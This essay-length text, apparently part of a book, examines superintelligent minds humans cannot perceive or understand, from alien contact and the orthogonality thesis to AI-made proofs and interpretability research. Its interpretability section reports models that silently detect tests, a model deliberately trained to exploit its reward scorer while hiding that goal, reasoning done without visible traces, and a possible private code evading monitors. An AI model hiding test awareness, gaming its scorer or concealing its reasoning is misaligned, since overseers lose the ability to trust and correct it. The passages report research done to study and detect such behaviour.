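Rakić and Katić call case 4 the most likely but do not explain why. Cases 1 and 4 both involve superior cognition, so case 4 can be more likely than case 1 only if intelligence and goodness tend to go together.

Bostrom (2012) argues in *The Superintelligent Will* that almost any level of intelligence could in principle be combined with almost any final goal, meaning something wanted for its own sake. He calls this the orthogonality thesis. By intelligence he means skill at predicting, planning and finding means to an end, which is as useful for counting grains of sand as for curing diseases. He allows a few exceptions, such as that a very simple mind could not hold a very complicated goal, and that an intelligent mind with a strong desire to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long.

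Even a very intelligent being might not replace a pointless goal with a better one. Häggström (2021) explains why in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*. Suppose a machine whose only goal is to make paperclips considers switching to preserving ecosystems. It would still judge the switch by the number of paperclips that would result. Switching would usually mean fewer paperclips, so the machine would keep its goal.

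Häggström also describes an exception. A more powerful machine threatens to destroy every paperclip it finds unless a paperclip-maximizing machine adopts the goal of preserving ecosystems, and promises 10¹⁷ paperclips if it does. The paperclip maximizer changes its goal because that leads to more paperclips. Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020), in *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis*, therefore distinguish two versions of the orthogonality thesis. The strong version, that almost any combination of intelligence and goal is possible in every environment, has counterexamples. These do not refute the weak version, that almost any combination is possible in some environment.

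Aliens would also have goals shaped by their environment. Bostrom expects evolved aliens to care about things like food, injury and offspring, and thinks a social species might be loyal to its group and resent cheats. Such aliens would be easier to understand than a machine whose goal was to count grains of sand, but their loyalty to one another would not protect humans. Baum and colleagues mention the more hopeful possibility that aggressive civilisations destroy themselves and only cooperative ones last. However, a civilisation could last by keeping peace among its own members and still be ruthless towards outsiders who could not fight back.

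The orthogonality thesis refutes the claim that a superior intelligence must be good, but it does not show that bad ones are as common as good ones. The thesis is about which minds are possible, and a possible kind of mind may be very rare.

Another argument for convergence is that intelligent beings would discover what is right and do it. Häggström points out that this requires three things to be true:

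1. Objective moral truths exist.
2. Any sufficiently intelligent being can discover them.
3. Any such being that knows them will act on them.

Philosophers dispute all three. Rakić's own work is a reason to doubt the third, because he holds that people often know what is right but lack the motivation to do it. Bostrom adds that a being could be excellent at planning and still lack whatever ability it takes to grasp moral truths.

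Even if all three were true, humans would be safe only if the moral truth favoured their survival. If it required as much pleasure as possible, a superintelligence might have to turn all available matter, including people, into whatever produces the most pleasure per kilogram. In a 2014 book that Häggström quotes, Bostrom suggests a compromise in which humans keep the Milky Way and the other hundred billion or so galaxies are used to produce pleasure.

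Rakić and Katić infer from history that superior beings would extend moral concern to humans. They cite the philosopher Peter Singer's idea of an expanding circle, in which people have gradually extended moral concern to slaves, women, other races and now animals. *AI Risk Skepticism* (2021) describes a similar argument that superintelligent machines should be benevolent, because humans grew less violent and more inclusive as they advanced.

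This history is encouraging, but it is weak evidence about intelligence, because the people who abolished slavery had much the same brains as the people who had practised it. Excluded groups also helped to widen the circle by demanding their rights. Animals cannot do that, and humans might not be able to make demands of a mind they could not perceive. Animals are the closest parallel to humans in case 4, and people's treatment of them has been mixed. Concern for animals has grown since Singer published the idea in 1981, but so has the number of land animals that people kill for food, now more than 80 billion a year.

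There is therefore no good reason to call case 4 the most likely. Nobody knows what proportion of superior minds would be kind to humans, and many might be indifferent to them.

### Harm without malice

An intelligence could destroy humanity without disliking humans. Bostrom argues that matter and energy are useful for almost any goal, so beings with very different goals would have reason to acquire them. Even a superintelligence that cared only about one planet could use the resources of others to defend that planet, or to run computers that worked out how to improve it. With spacecraft that copy themselves, it would need only one launch to start collecting those resources.

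The Earth catches only about one two-billionth of the Sun's light, so a civilisation that surrounded the Sun with solar panels would lose almost no energy by leaving a gap for sunlight to reach the Earth. A being that cared about humans even slightly might leave that gap, but one that did not care at all would have no reason to, and the Earth would freeze as a side effect.

The danger that an unseen intelligence would take the Earth's materials comes mostly from newcomers. An intelligence that had been near the Earth for millions of years and wanted those materials could have taken them long ago. If such an intelligence is here, it probably wants something else, or wants to leave the Earth as it is.

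Baum and colleagues divide the possible outcomes of contact with aliens into beneficial, neutral and harmful. They count any effect on humanity as contact, even if humans and aliens never meet. The last column of the table shows which outcomes could still happen if humans never noticed the aliens.

| Outcome | Examples | Possible if humans never noticed? |
|---|---|---|
| Beneficial | Learning that aliens exist; discussing science with them; getting help with hunger or disease; defeating an attack and copying the attackers' technology | Only help that people would credit to luck or their own efforts |
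| Neutral | Aliens who hide, pass by or do not wish to communicate; signals that turn out to be dull; stranded aliens who are a nuisance | Yes, if the aliens hide, pass by or stay silent |
| Harmful | Attack or enslavement; accidental disease; runaway machines; a physics experiment that goes wrong; a message with dangerous instructions | Yes, in most cases, although people would notice the damage |

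The harmful scenarios are the most numerous, but Baum and colleagues warn that this does not make harm more likely, and they give no probabilities. If the aliens go unnoticed, most of the harms remain but most of the benefits disappear, because people would have to know about the aliens to learn from them.

Baum and colleagues also show that aliens with good intentions can be dangerous. They distinguish selfish aliens, who value only their own civilisation, from universalist aliens, who value something, such as life or civilisations, wherever it occurs. Universalists who valued life might destroy humans if they could use the Earth's resources to support more lives. Universalists who valued civilisations might attack humans early, before humans could spread and threaten others. Some people who value ecosystems already argue that the Earth would be better off with no humans or far fewer. Rakić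 and Katić's case 4 could therefore be dangerous even if the beings in it were unselfish.

### A duty to die out?

Rakić and Katić conclude from case 4 that if humans knew they were morally inferior, they would have a moral duty to let the superior beings continue to exist and, if necessary, to accept their own extinction. Rakić and Katić hope that this extinction would be gradual and painless. They suggest that it might be a change to some other form of existence, but offer no evidence for this.

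Being morally better does not normally give anyone a claim on another person's life. A selfish man has no duty to give up his heart to save a saint, even if he admits that the saint is the better person.

Humans would also need to know that the beings really were superior. Malevolent beings who wanted the Earth could claim to be superior, and if they were clever enough, they would be just as convincing as beings who really were, so the claim would have a likelihood ratio close to 1. A request that humanity die out might even be evidence against the claim, since Rakić and Katić expect morally superior beings to respect human rights and not to use people as instruments.

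In *The Human Prejudice*, the philosopher Bernard Williams gives a more general reason to resist. Critics call it "speciesism" to favour humans because they are human, and compare it to racism. Some assume that anyone who favours humans must think humans are important to the universe. Williams replies that nothing is important to the universe, because it has no point of view, and that humans are more important to us. A critic may prefer to favour beings for their intelligence or self-awareness, but humans value these qualities from a human point of view too.

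Williams then imagines kindly aliens who are much better than humans at running peaceful societies. They have found that strong attachments to a species or culture cause trouble, and they propose to remove these attachments from humans painlessly. Some people would collaborate, and others would resist under a banner such as "Defend humanity". Williams compares the resisters to a group that defends its culture against a more powerful one. He argues that loyalty to one's species is an ethical idea people already have but seldom need to mention, because no other species on Earth can argue back.

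Suppose these fair-minded aliens decide that this part of the universe will never improve until humans are gone. People who have rejected all loyalty to their species might have to agree, since any reluctance could be one more prejudice. Williams thinks the only question left would then be "Which side are you on?"

Grau (2016), in *A Sensible Speciesism?*, quotes Singer's answer to Williams's question: "I'm on the side that does what is right." Singer thinks it far-fetched that a fair judge would find no alternative to removing humanity, but says that in that case people should reject their tribal instinct. The ethicist Julian Savulescu similarly allows that we might have reason to save vastly superior lives rather than continue the human line, though he adds that self-interest could still make it rational to resist. Grau, who defends Williams, objects that the point about self-interest doesn't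 address Williams's question, which was whether resistance could be morally justified.

They also disagree about the impartial observer, an imaginary figure who takes everyone's suffering equally into account. Williams argues that anyone who actually felt all the world's suffering would find it unbearable and want to destroy the planet. Singer and Savulescu reply that he has left out happiness. Grau answers that happiness would be little consolation to anyone in such torment. Singer and Savulescu have the better argument, because an observer can take pain into account without feeling it, as doctors do when they decide which patient to treat first.

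Williams is more convincing about loyalty. He shows that "they are human" can be an ethical reason, but not how strong that reason is. It would hardly justify killing a trillion innocent aliens to save a thousand people.

But the duty Rakić and Katić describe does not follow from impartiality either. An impartial judge would count the interests of eight billion people and ask whether the two species could live apart, perhaps under the non-aggression pact Williams mentions. The judge would accept human extinction only if every alternative were worse, and the aliens' good character would not be enough to show that.

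### Would it be bad if humanity ended?

Torres (2025), in *If Artificial Superintelligence Were to Cause Our Extinction*, imagines a superintelligence that invents a new kind of physics, which human minds cannot grasp. Everyone dies within a week, for reasons no human could ever understand. Torres doubts this will happen, and uses the story to ask exactly why it would be bad.

Torres separates the process of going extinct from the state of being extinct, like the difference between dying and being dead. Nearly everyone agrees that a process that causes suffering and early deaths is bad, but they disagree about the state that follows. *Equivalence* views hold that it adds nothing to the badness of the process. *Further-loss* views hold that it is bad in itself, because of what could otherwise have existed. *Pro-extinctionist* views hold that it is better than continuing to exist. Torres compares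 a violent extinction with one in which a superintelligence uses honest arguments to persuade everyone to stop having children.

| View | The superintelligence kills everyone | Everyone freely stops having children |
|---|---|---|
| Equivalence | Very bad, because of the suffering and early deaths | Not bad |
| Further-loss | Very bad, often mainly because of what is lost afterwards | Still very bad |
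| Pro-extinctionist | The killing is very bad, but the world is better afterwards | Good |

Some philosophers estimate that at least 10⁵⁸ digital people could live in the future, and think that losing those lives would be far worse than the deaths of everyone alive today. The philosopher Derek Parfit thought that the difference between 99% and 100% of people dying was much greater than the difference between peace and 99% dying, because only the death of everyone would rule out a recovery.

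Torres holds an equivalence view, with some qualifications, but still considers a violent extinction unimaginably terrible. People who knew that humanity was ending would also suffer an unusual despair, because they could not comfort one another with the thought that life would go on. But if the cause were unobservable, they might not realise until very late that everyone was going to die.

The gradual, painless end that Rakić and Katić hope for would not be bad on an equivalence view, provided people freely chose it. On a further-loss view, it would matter what the superior beings did afterwards. The existence of morally superior beings would defeat one argument for preserving humanity, which is that humans may be the only moral agents in the universe. Humans might also expect such beings to continue the search for scientific truth. But human music, jokes and friendships would end, and so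 would the memory of everyone who had ever lived, unless the superior beings preserved it.

### How could an incomprehensible being help?

Superior beings could also offer an existential opportunity. Rakić and Katić hope that humans could learn from them and improve cognitively and morally. They also imagine that one faction might reward humans for help against another. They admit that this would put humans in an unenviable position, because the faction could lose, or win and no longer need them. Baum and colleagues suggest that aliens might send advice on avoiding technological disasters or help to end poverty and disease, although they suspect that alien knowledge would be less useful for social problems.

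People can use an answer without understanding whoever found it. Finding two whole numbers greater than 1 whose product is 8,051 takes some work, but anyone can check that 83 × 97 is correct. Similarly, people who understood an alien's message could check a mathematical proof in it line by line, or test a medicine it described in a clinical trial. But a trial might miss a harm that appeared only after 30 years, and a being much cleverer than the testers could design a harmful medicine that would pass. Accepting a proof would be safer than accepting a machine that nobody knew how to examine.

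Moral advice would be harder to check. People would learn little if superior beings told them to keep their promises, but if the beings called some ordinary practice a terrible wrong, people would need to understand the reasons, or they would only be obeying. People also could not learn from the example of beings they could not observe. Rakić and Katić's hope of moral improvement therefore depends on beings that humans could observe and partly understand.

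Of the benefits a superior unseen intelligence could provide, protection requires the least human understanding. It could deflect an asteroid that nobody had seen, and people would never know they had been in danger. They also could not distinguish its protection from good luck, so they would have no reason to count on it.

Humans have been both a danger and a benefit to the California condor. In the early 1980s, when only about two dozen condors were left, zookeepers began raising chicks with hand puppets that looked like adult condors, so the chicks would not get used to people. More than 500 condors are alive today, and none of them knows why the species survived. People had also caused much of the original decline, though most of them had nothing against condors, by shooting the birds and leaving lead ammunition in the carcasses they eat.

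## Is advanced AI becoming an intelligence that humans cannot follow?

People can examine an AI system in more detail than they can examine any animal. A language model, the kind of system behind today's chatbots, contains a very large collection of numbers called weights. It converts text into numbers and combines them with the weights in a long series of simple calculations to predict what text comes next. Its developers can record every intermediate number, rerun the calculation, or change one number to see what difference it makes.

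People can usually detect an AI system, but they often struggle to understand it. A training program, rather than an engineer, sets a model's weights by adjusting them a little at a time to improve its output. Developers can therefore have a complete record of what a model did without understanding much about why it did it.

People might be unable to predict what a more capable mind will do but fully understand its actions afterwards. If they still could not understand its methods after years of study, that would be much better evidence that some minds are permanently beyond human understanding.

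### Predicting the result but not the moves

In the 1960s the science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge proposed a story about a man with greatly increased intelligence. The editor John Campbell turned it down and told Vinge that nobody could write it. In a 1993 essay, Vinge argued that, for much the same reason, people cannot forecast what will happen once machines are much more intelligent than humans.

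Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the dangers of AI, uses chess to explain the difficulty of following an advanced AI. Anyone who could predict every move of a chess program could play as well as the program by making the same moves. Someone who regularly loses to it therefore cannot predict all its moves, but can still predict that it will win.

Chess ratings show how confident that prediction can be. If one player's rating is *D* points higher than the other's, the stronger player's expected score in each game, counting a win as 1 and a draw as ½, is

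expected score = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^(−*D*/400))

1. With no gap, this is 1 ÷ (1 + 1), or 0.5.
2. With a gap of 400 points, it is 1 ÷ (1 + 0.1), or about 0.91.
3. With a gap of 800 points, it is 1 ÷ (1 + 0.01), or about 0.99.

Rating lists suggest that the best chess programs are roughly 800 points ahead of the best human players, although the two seldom play each other. At that gap, a world champion could expect to score about one point in 100 games, perhaps by drawing two. Predicting every move the program makes in a game would be far harder. Even if the champion had a 60% chance of guessing each move correctly, the chance of guessing 40 in a row would be about 1 in 750 million.

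People can make this forecast only because they know that the program is trying to win and how it has done in the past. Outside games, they may not know a system's goal or its record. Intelligence is compatible with almost any goal, so people cannot infer what a system will try to do from how capable it is.

A good record can also be misleading. In 2023 the amateur Go player Kellin Pelrine won 14 of 15 games against KataGo, a program that normally beats the best professionals. He used a trick that another program had found by searching for KataGo's weaknesses. Hardly any human opponent would have fallen for it. KataGo's earlier results were almost useless for predicting how it would cope with this trick.

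The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy has turned Yudkowsky's point into a short proof. If people could always predict a superintelligence's decisions, they could make equally good decisions themselves. It would then be no more intelligent than they are, so it would not be a superintelligence. But this shows only that people cannot predict every decision. A beginner can predict a grandmaster's move when there is an obvious checkmate, and can always predict that a bishop will not move along a row.

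Yampolskiy (2020) concludes in *On Controllability of AI* that people cannot fully control advanced AI, and that partial control is not enough when humanity's survival is at stake. He accepts that people can completely verify a program that plays noughts and crosses. But people's inability to predict an AI's moves is not enough to establish his conclusion. A competent club player cannot foresee a chess program's moves, but will still beat it if it starts without its queen and rooks. How much a superior mind could achieve depends on its resources as well as how well it thinks.

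The danger is also hard to argue about because superior minds are unpredictable. Sceptics reasonably ask for a detailed account of how an AI could destroy humanity. But Nielsen (2024) points out in *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?* that any method people can describe in detail did not take a superhuman mind to find. His example of a surprising method is the atomic bomb, which can destroy a city by bringing together two inert pieces of metal, each light enough for one person to carry. Admiral William Leahy, who had taught physics and chemistry at the US Naval Academy, insisted that the bomb would never go off.

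In a less extreme example from Yudkowsky, people in the tenth century could have thought of several ways to cool a house, such as diverting a stream through it, but they would not have thought of an air conditioner. Even with the plans, they could not have explained why it blew cold air, because nobody knew how a gas's temperature changes when it expands. They could have learned this, however, as schoolchildren do now.

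Someone could use Nielsen's point to excuse any vague threat, including Sagan's dragon. It is more credible for AI because machines have already found good methods that experts did not foresee, while nobody can point to a similar record for hidden minds. In 2016 the program AlphaGo played a move against the Go champion Lee Sedol that several commentators took for a mistake. The program had estimated a 1 in 10,000 chance that a human would play it, and it won the game.

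### Can people learn what machines find?

Go players were baffled only briefly. In a 2023 study, Minkyu Shin and colleagues used a modern Go program to judge the quality of more than 5.8 million moves that professionals played between 1950 and 2021. The quality had changed little for decades, but it rose soon after AlphaGo's victories, and players also began to choose more moves that nobody had tried before. Some of this was probably memorisation, since players could copy a program's opening moves without knowing why they were good.

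Lisa Schut and colleagues tested learning more directly in a 2025 chess study in *PNAS*. They used AlphaZero, a program that learned chess entirely by playing against itself.

1. They recorded AlphaZero's internal activity as it chose between stronger and weaker lines of play, and looked for patterns that distinguished the stronger lines. They treated each pattern as a concept.
2. They kept a concept only if example positions could teach it to an earlier, weaker version of AlphaZero. They also discarded concepts that human games already seemed to contain.
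3. They gave four leading grandmasters puzzles that involved the remaining concepts, then showed them AlphaZero's solutions, and finally gave them new puzzles based on the same concepts.

All four grandmasters scored higher on the new puzzles, by 6 to 42 percentage points. They learned only from examples, because nobody could put the concepts into words.

The result is encouraging but rests on very little data. Each grandmaster had about a dozen puzzles in each round, so the smallest gain was a single puzzle, and no comparison group practised without seeing AlphaZero's solutions. The researchers also excluded every concept that a weaker program could not learn. The study therefore suggests that people can learn some of what AlphaZero found, but it cannot show how much.

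Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has written that AI predicts DNA and protein sequence data well, but that the patterns behind its predictions are often hard for people to understand and give them little insight into biology. Biologists can still use such predictions because they can check them in a laboratory.

### Proofs that people can check but not explain

Mathematics is a better test of understanding, because a proof is supposed to contain everything needed to see that a result is true. In 2026, AI systems began to produce important proofs faster than mathematicians could read them. Many came with code in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check each step of a proof.

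One of these proofs concerned 3-SAT, the problem of whether *n* switches can be set to satisfy a list of conditions, each involving three switches. There are 2ⁿ possible settings, so trying them all becomes impractical as *n* grows. The Exponential Time Hypothesis, which Russell Impagliazzo and Mohan Paturi introduced in 1999, stated that any method needs at least 2ᶜⁿ steps for some fixed *c* greater than zero. If so, adding a certain number of switches would always double the work. In October 2026 OpenAI announced a method that takes fewer steps than the hypothesis allows, together with a Lean proof, and Anthropic soon released its own.

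People caught up quickly. The complexity theorist Lance Fortnow reported in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (Computational Complexity, 2026) that Ryan O'Donnell and Shiva Kintali had posted simpler proofs within days, aiming for simplicity instead of the fastest possible method. The web page for Anthropic's version, *A 2ᵒ⁽ⁿ⁾ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026), was labeled "Human understanding: some parts". A month later, *An elementary refutation of ETH* (Cook, 2026) described an even simpler proof.

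The Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about how the prime numbers are distributed, is a harder case. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof he had made with the company's model Claude. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) describes it as about 17 million lines of Lean code with no readable paper. Someone reading one line a second for eight hours a day would need about 590 days to finish. Two organisations that maintain Lean and its mathematical library confirmed the proof the next day.

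Mathematicians know that the Riemann hypothesis is true, but *After the heroes* (McBurnett, 2026) quotes Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London as saying that "we don't even know why the theorem is true".

It is too early to say that mathematicians will never understand the proof. *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Landymore, 2026) reports that a written version would run to 60,000 pages, and that Alpöge's earlier figure of more than 250,000 was a joke. Alpöge expects most of those pages to turn out to be unnecessary. The number theorist Filippo Nuccio told *Quanta Magazine* that the argument draws on most of the number theory of the past 50 years, which means that much of it uses concepts people invented. So far, the proof looks more like the chess explanation that a child could not follow than like a truth that requires an idea humans cannot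 conceive.

Researchers also failed to understand some correct proofs long before advanced AI. In 1985 Fortnow, then a graduate student, spent many hours checking every step of a handwritten proof by Johan Håstad. When he began to present it, his adviser stopped him and asked for the intuition. "I had nothing," he recalls in Computational Complexity's *Reading Messy Proofs* (2026). He properly understood the result only years later, when he and Sophie Laplante wrote a different proof of it. He also gave up on fully understanding the first proof of the PCP theorem, a famous result that Irit Dinur later proved more simply.

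Terence Tao argues that mathematicians should now value this later work more and being the first to prove something less. In a lecture that McBurnett quotes, he says the best outcome is for a result to be "given its right proof rather than its first proof".

### What a checked proof leaves out

A computer check does not tell readers why a theorem is true, and it can leave other gaps. In Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), Buzzard explains that people must run some tests of their own before they trust AI-written Lean code, such as confirming that the formal statement means the same as the ordinary one. The Lean organisations made such checks for the Riemann hypothesis, which was possible because the statement is short, even though the proof is enormous.

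The readable version of a proof may also differ from the one the computer checked. *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) examines OpenAI's proof about the equations that describe flowing liquids and gases. An AI system had translated the written argument into Lean, and the paper found that the two did not correspond. Lean accepts any valid proof of the theorem, so a translation can pass even if it proves the theorem differently from the written argument. Someone who studies the written argument carefully might therefore learn an explanation that nobody has checked.

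Most people have to take either version on trust. Benjamin Friedman, a mathematician in Montreal, says in Proofs and Prompts' *Human skepticism and formal verification* (2026) that he believes results checked in Lean, but that this is "basically an appeal to authority" until he studies them himself. The same is true of most results that people have proved, as Fortnow's experience with the PCP theorem shows. Lean's authority is at least easy to test. On the day Alpöge released his proof, another mathematician posted Alessandro Masullo's 940-page draft proof of the same hypothesis. People could read that draft, but within hours readers using AI models had reported problems in it.

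The philosophers De Toffoli and Duede, in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, argue that people must be able to share and understand a real proof, and gain insight from it. By that definition, Alpöge's code is not a proof yet. But their argument is partly about what the word "proof" means, and their complaint that AI proofs give no insight does not fit the Exponential Time Hypothesis result, which people were explaining to one another within a week. Their stronger point is that insight has uses that an answer alone lacks. Aaronson (2026), in *The Mathocalypse*, expects mathematicians to do many new things with the ideas in OpenAI's papers, but only if and when they understand them.

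The volume of machine-made mathematics may be a bigger obstacle to human understanding than its difficulty. On 6 October 2026 OpenAI released 722 papers. Friedman reports that OpenAI's models had worked for an average of three hours on each result. A mathematician who needed two months to digest each paper would take 120 years to get through them all. A hundred mathematicians could do it in just over a year, but by then the models would have produced many more. Humans could therefore lose track of machine-made mathematics even if they could understand every piece of it.

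### Reading a model from the inside

People might also try to understand the systems that find these proofs. Interpretability researchers study a model's activations, the intermediate numbers it computes, to find out why it behaves as it does. Anthropic's team long hoped to explain models completely by breaking them into understandable parts and describing how the parts work together. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that over the past year the team has shifted towards work that it expects to help AI safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Smith, Nanda and colleagues, 2025) explains that Google DeepMind's team had already given up on ambitious reverse-engineering in favour of more practical goals.

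Partial methods can still reveal a good deal. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one copy of a model to describe an activation in words and another copy to reconstruct the activation from the description alone. If the reconstruction resembles the original activation, the description must have contained much of the relevant information.

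Using this method, the researchers found cases in which Claude Opus 4.6 had apparently recognised that it was being tested but had not said so. These cases raise Feyerabend's problem with shy birds again, because if a system behaves well whenever it detects a test, its behaviour in tests is weak evidence of how it will behave elsewhere. But unlike birdwatchers, researchers who can read activations have some chance of noticing when a system has detected a test.

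However, the descriptions are not always reliable. Training rewards the two copies for accurate reconstruction, but does not directly reward true or understandable descriptions. In principle, the copies could develop a private code in which an innocent-looking phrase stood for something else. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore checked their main findings with other methods.

A crude method is sometimes enough to change how a model behaves. In the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind discusses how Anthropic dealt with Claude Sonnet 4.5, an earlier model that often recognised tests. Researchers can compare a model's average activations on two kinds of text and use the difference to make the model less likely to treat a situation as a test. They can do this without knowing how the rest of the model works.

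Researchers have also tested whether people can discover a goal deliberately hidden in an AI model. In 2025 Anthropic trained a model to exploit known errors in the system that scored its answers, then asked four teams to find out what was wrong with it. Three teams succeeded. The fourth, which could exchange messages with the model but had no access to its activations or training data, failed. People facing an alien mind would have at most as much access as that team had.

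Some researchers are more hopeful about a full explanation. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, discusses recent work by the company Goodfire on neurons, the small units that make up a network. Removing the weakest 92% of neuron activations increased a model's error by only 2.9%, and most of the neurons seemed to have a single role that researchers could describe. This is good news, but describing individual neurons does not yet explain how they produce a proof together. A description that fits a neuron on ordinary text might also fail in an unusual situation, and dangerous behaviour is likely to be unusual.

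Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and people or other models can read it. This is an easier way to follow models, but it is becoming less dependable. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing its reasoning down. The UK's AI Security Institute warns in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that several features that let people monitor AI systems are weakening.

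People know far more about the inside of a language model than they did five years ago, but the models have also become much more capable, so people's understanding may not have kept up with them.

### Could a network of agents become intelligent unnoticed?

People usually know which AI systems exist because someone has to build and pay for them. But an ability could appear in a group of systems without anyone having built it on purpose. In *Distributional AGI Safety* (2025), Nenad Tomašev and colleagues at Google DeepMind suggest that artificial general intelligence (AGI) might emerge this way, from many narrower agents that trade services and divide up work. They call this "patchwork AGI". AGI usually means AI that can match people at nearly all intellectual tasks, and most safety research assumes that it will be a single system.

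Human societies already work in a similar way, producing things that no single person knows how to make. In a 1958 essay, Leonard Read gave the example of the pencil, which gets made even though no one person can fell the cedar, mine the graphite and also mix the lacquer.

Tests of individual agents could miss what a group can do. Suppose a project has five stages, and each of five agents succeeds 95% of the time at its own stage and 10% of the time at each of the others.

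1. An agent working alone completes the project with probability 0.95 × 0.1⁴, or about 1 in 10,000. Anyone who tested the agents one at a time would conclude that none of them could do it.
2. If each agent does its own stage, the probability is 0.95⁵, or about 77%.
3. If each of the four handovers between agents also goes wrong 20% of the time, the probability falls to 0.77 × 0.8⁴, or about 32%.

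A large group of specialist agents can easily perform worse than a single good system, because agents misunderstand one another, repeat work and pass on mistakes. As individual models become more general, there is also less reason to expect that general ability will appear first in such a group.

It would also be hard for such a network to stay completely hidden, because it would use electricity and computer time, and its agents would have to exchange messages that somebody could record. But people might not examine those records. The first fast radio burst lay in an archive for about six years before anyone noticed it, and a company that checks its own agents might never see the messages they exchange with agents belonging to others. In the terms used for alien minds, the network could therefore go unnoticed even though it would be detectable.

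A network that could do many things might, like a market, have no goal of its own and so not be a mind, but it could still do damage. On 6 May 2010, trading programs helped push US share prices down by about 9% in one afternoon, though prices recovered most of the loss within minutes. The crash was obvious immediately, but regulators took nearly five months to publish an explanation. Yampolskiy argues that several AI systems are harder to make safe than one, and in the crash each program may have been doing roughly what its owner intended.

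### What AI can tell us about other minds

People observe present AI very well but understand it only partly, so it belongs in the same part of the table as the sperm whales. It shows that human intelligence is not the highest possible, at least in chess, Go and some of mathematics, and that people can meet methods they did not foresee and cannot quickly explain. We therefore know that minds superior to ours in some respects exist, without having to speculate about distant planets. Present AI does not support the idea that such minds could be undetectable.

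AI also provides some evidence about how different minds can be. AlphaZero learned chess without data from human games, yet in 2022 Thomas McGrath and colleagues reported that its network contained many concepts that human players use, such as king safety. Minsky would have expected this, since he thought that minds with separate origins would arrive at the same useful ideas. But people invented chess, and it is played on a board with only 64 squares, so AlphaZero's concepts had fewer ways to differ from ours than an alien's would.

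Language models have even more in common with people, because they learn mostly from human writing. If people struggle to understand even these models, it is reasonable to expect that an alien intelligence that has never read human writing would be much harder to understand. This is weaker evidence that understanding it would be impossible, because people have studied language models for only a few years and have made progress on many of the parts they have studied closely.

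AI systems can also explain things to people, which an alien might not do. Fortnow notes that a reader who gets stuck in a proof can now ask one to explain the difficult step. The explanation might be wrong, but the reader can check it against the proof. Researchers who doubt what a model tells them can also run copies of it from the same starting point thousands of times, changing one thing at a time. The scientists in *Solaris* could not do this, because they had only one ocean and it never gave them the same result twice.

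## Should possible unseen superintelligences change what we do, including how we build AI?

Researchers can copy an AI system and test it thousands of times, but they cannot do this with superintelligences that may already exist elsewhere. In *AI Creation and the Cosmic Host*, Bostrom argues that people who build AI should take such beings into account anyway. The manuscript is a draft in outline form, and its argument has six main steps:

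1. There is probably a cosmic host, whose preferences dominate at the largest scale of the cosmos.
2. The host may care about what happens in places it does not control, which may include the Earth.
3. It may be able to influence those places indirectly.
4. Its members may share norms, much as people share laws and customs.
5. People would have moral and prudential (self-interested) reasons to respect these norms.
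6. People therefore have reason to make any superintelligence they build a "good cosmic citizen" that respects the norms too.

### Why there might be a host

Our world may be a simulation, in which case whoever runs it belongs to the host. Bostrom's 2003 simulation argument concludes that at least one of three claims is true: almost no civilisation like ours survives long enough to be able to simulate whole histories of people like its ancestors, almost none that can do so chooses to, or almost everyone with experiences like ours is in a simulation. For example, if one civilisation in 100 ran 1,000 such simulations, each with as many people as a real history, there would be ten simulated histories for every real one, and about 91% of people like us would be simulated.

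Bostrom's simulation argument assumes that simulated people would be conscious, which some philosophers doubt. It also relies on what we know about computers, and if we live in a simulation, computers outside it might be different. Bostrom could answer that anyone misled about computers by a simulation is already in one. But the argument doesn't establish which of its three claims is true, and civilisations might well die out or lose interest before they simulate anyone.

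The host could also consist of advanced civilisations in an infinite or extremely large universe, although Bostrom grants that the part we can observe may contain none. Some theories in physics imply many other universes, which could have their own civilisations. Gods would also count as a host, as would a superintelligence that humans build in the future. Cannon, who is religious, argues in *God the Cosmic Host, and AI Creation* (2024) that the host functions as God, even if it isn't called God.

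All these possibilities make it more likely that a host exists, but they describe very different hosts. A simulator could end our world at any time, while a civilisation in another universe might never be able to affect us. A superintelligence that nobody has built yet has no wishes for us to respect. In an infinite universe, each powerful civilisation might dominate only its own region. Bostrom allows for a host whose members work against one another, but such a host might have no shared preferences for anyone to follow.

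### How a host could influence us from far away

A host might leave our part of the cosmos alone because it is too far away or because it has a reason to hold back. Bostrom compares the second case to parents who hope their child will take over the family farm. If they had a serum that would make the child want to, they might not use it, out of respect for the child's freedom, but they would still care what the child chose.

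A host could influence people it cannot reach if it can predict what they will do. Suppose a distant civilisation looks after a billion humanlike beings, and treats them well only if it predicts that civilisations like ours will build considerate AI. If we care about those beings, we have a reason to build considerate AI, even though we will never exchange signals with that civilisation. But this holds only if we can guess what the civilisation is doing. More directly, a superintelligence that humans built might one day meet or join the host.

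Bostrom suggests two ways in which the host's members could come to share norms. They might develop along similar lines until they want similar things, or they might agree on rules despite wanting different things. Two countries at war, for instance, may both want a strong arbitrator to make them stop.

People would have a self-interested reason to respect such norms if the host's treatment of them depended on their behaviour. Bostrom also offers three moral reasons. Morality might partly consist of these norms. People might owe the host some courtesy, just as a passenger in a sleeping compartment should leave the window open if everyone else has asked. Or the host might know more about right and wrong than humans do.

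However, the passenger has heard what the others want, whereas nobody has heard from the host. The claim about moral knowledge is also uncertain because, as Bostrom himself pointed out in 2012, a being can plan very well without being good at ethics.

A good cosmic citizen would cooperate and would not insist on its own idea of a fair share. A cosmic voting system might give one vote to each person, each civilisation or each joule of energy, and Bostrom thinks humans should not demand whichever system they like best.

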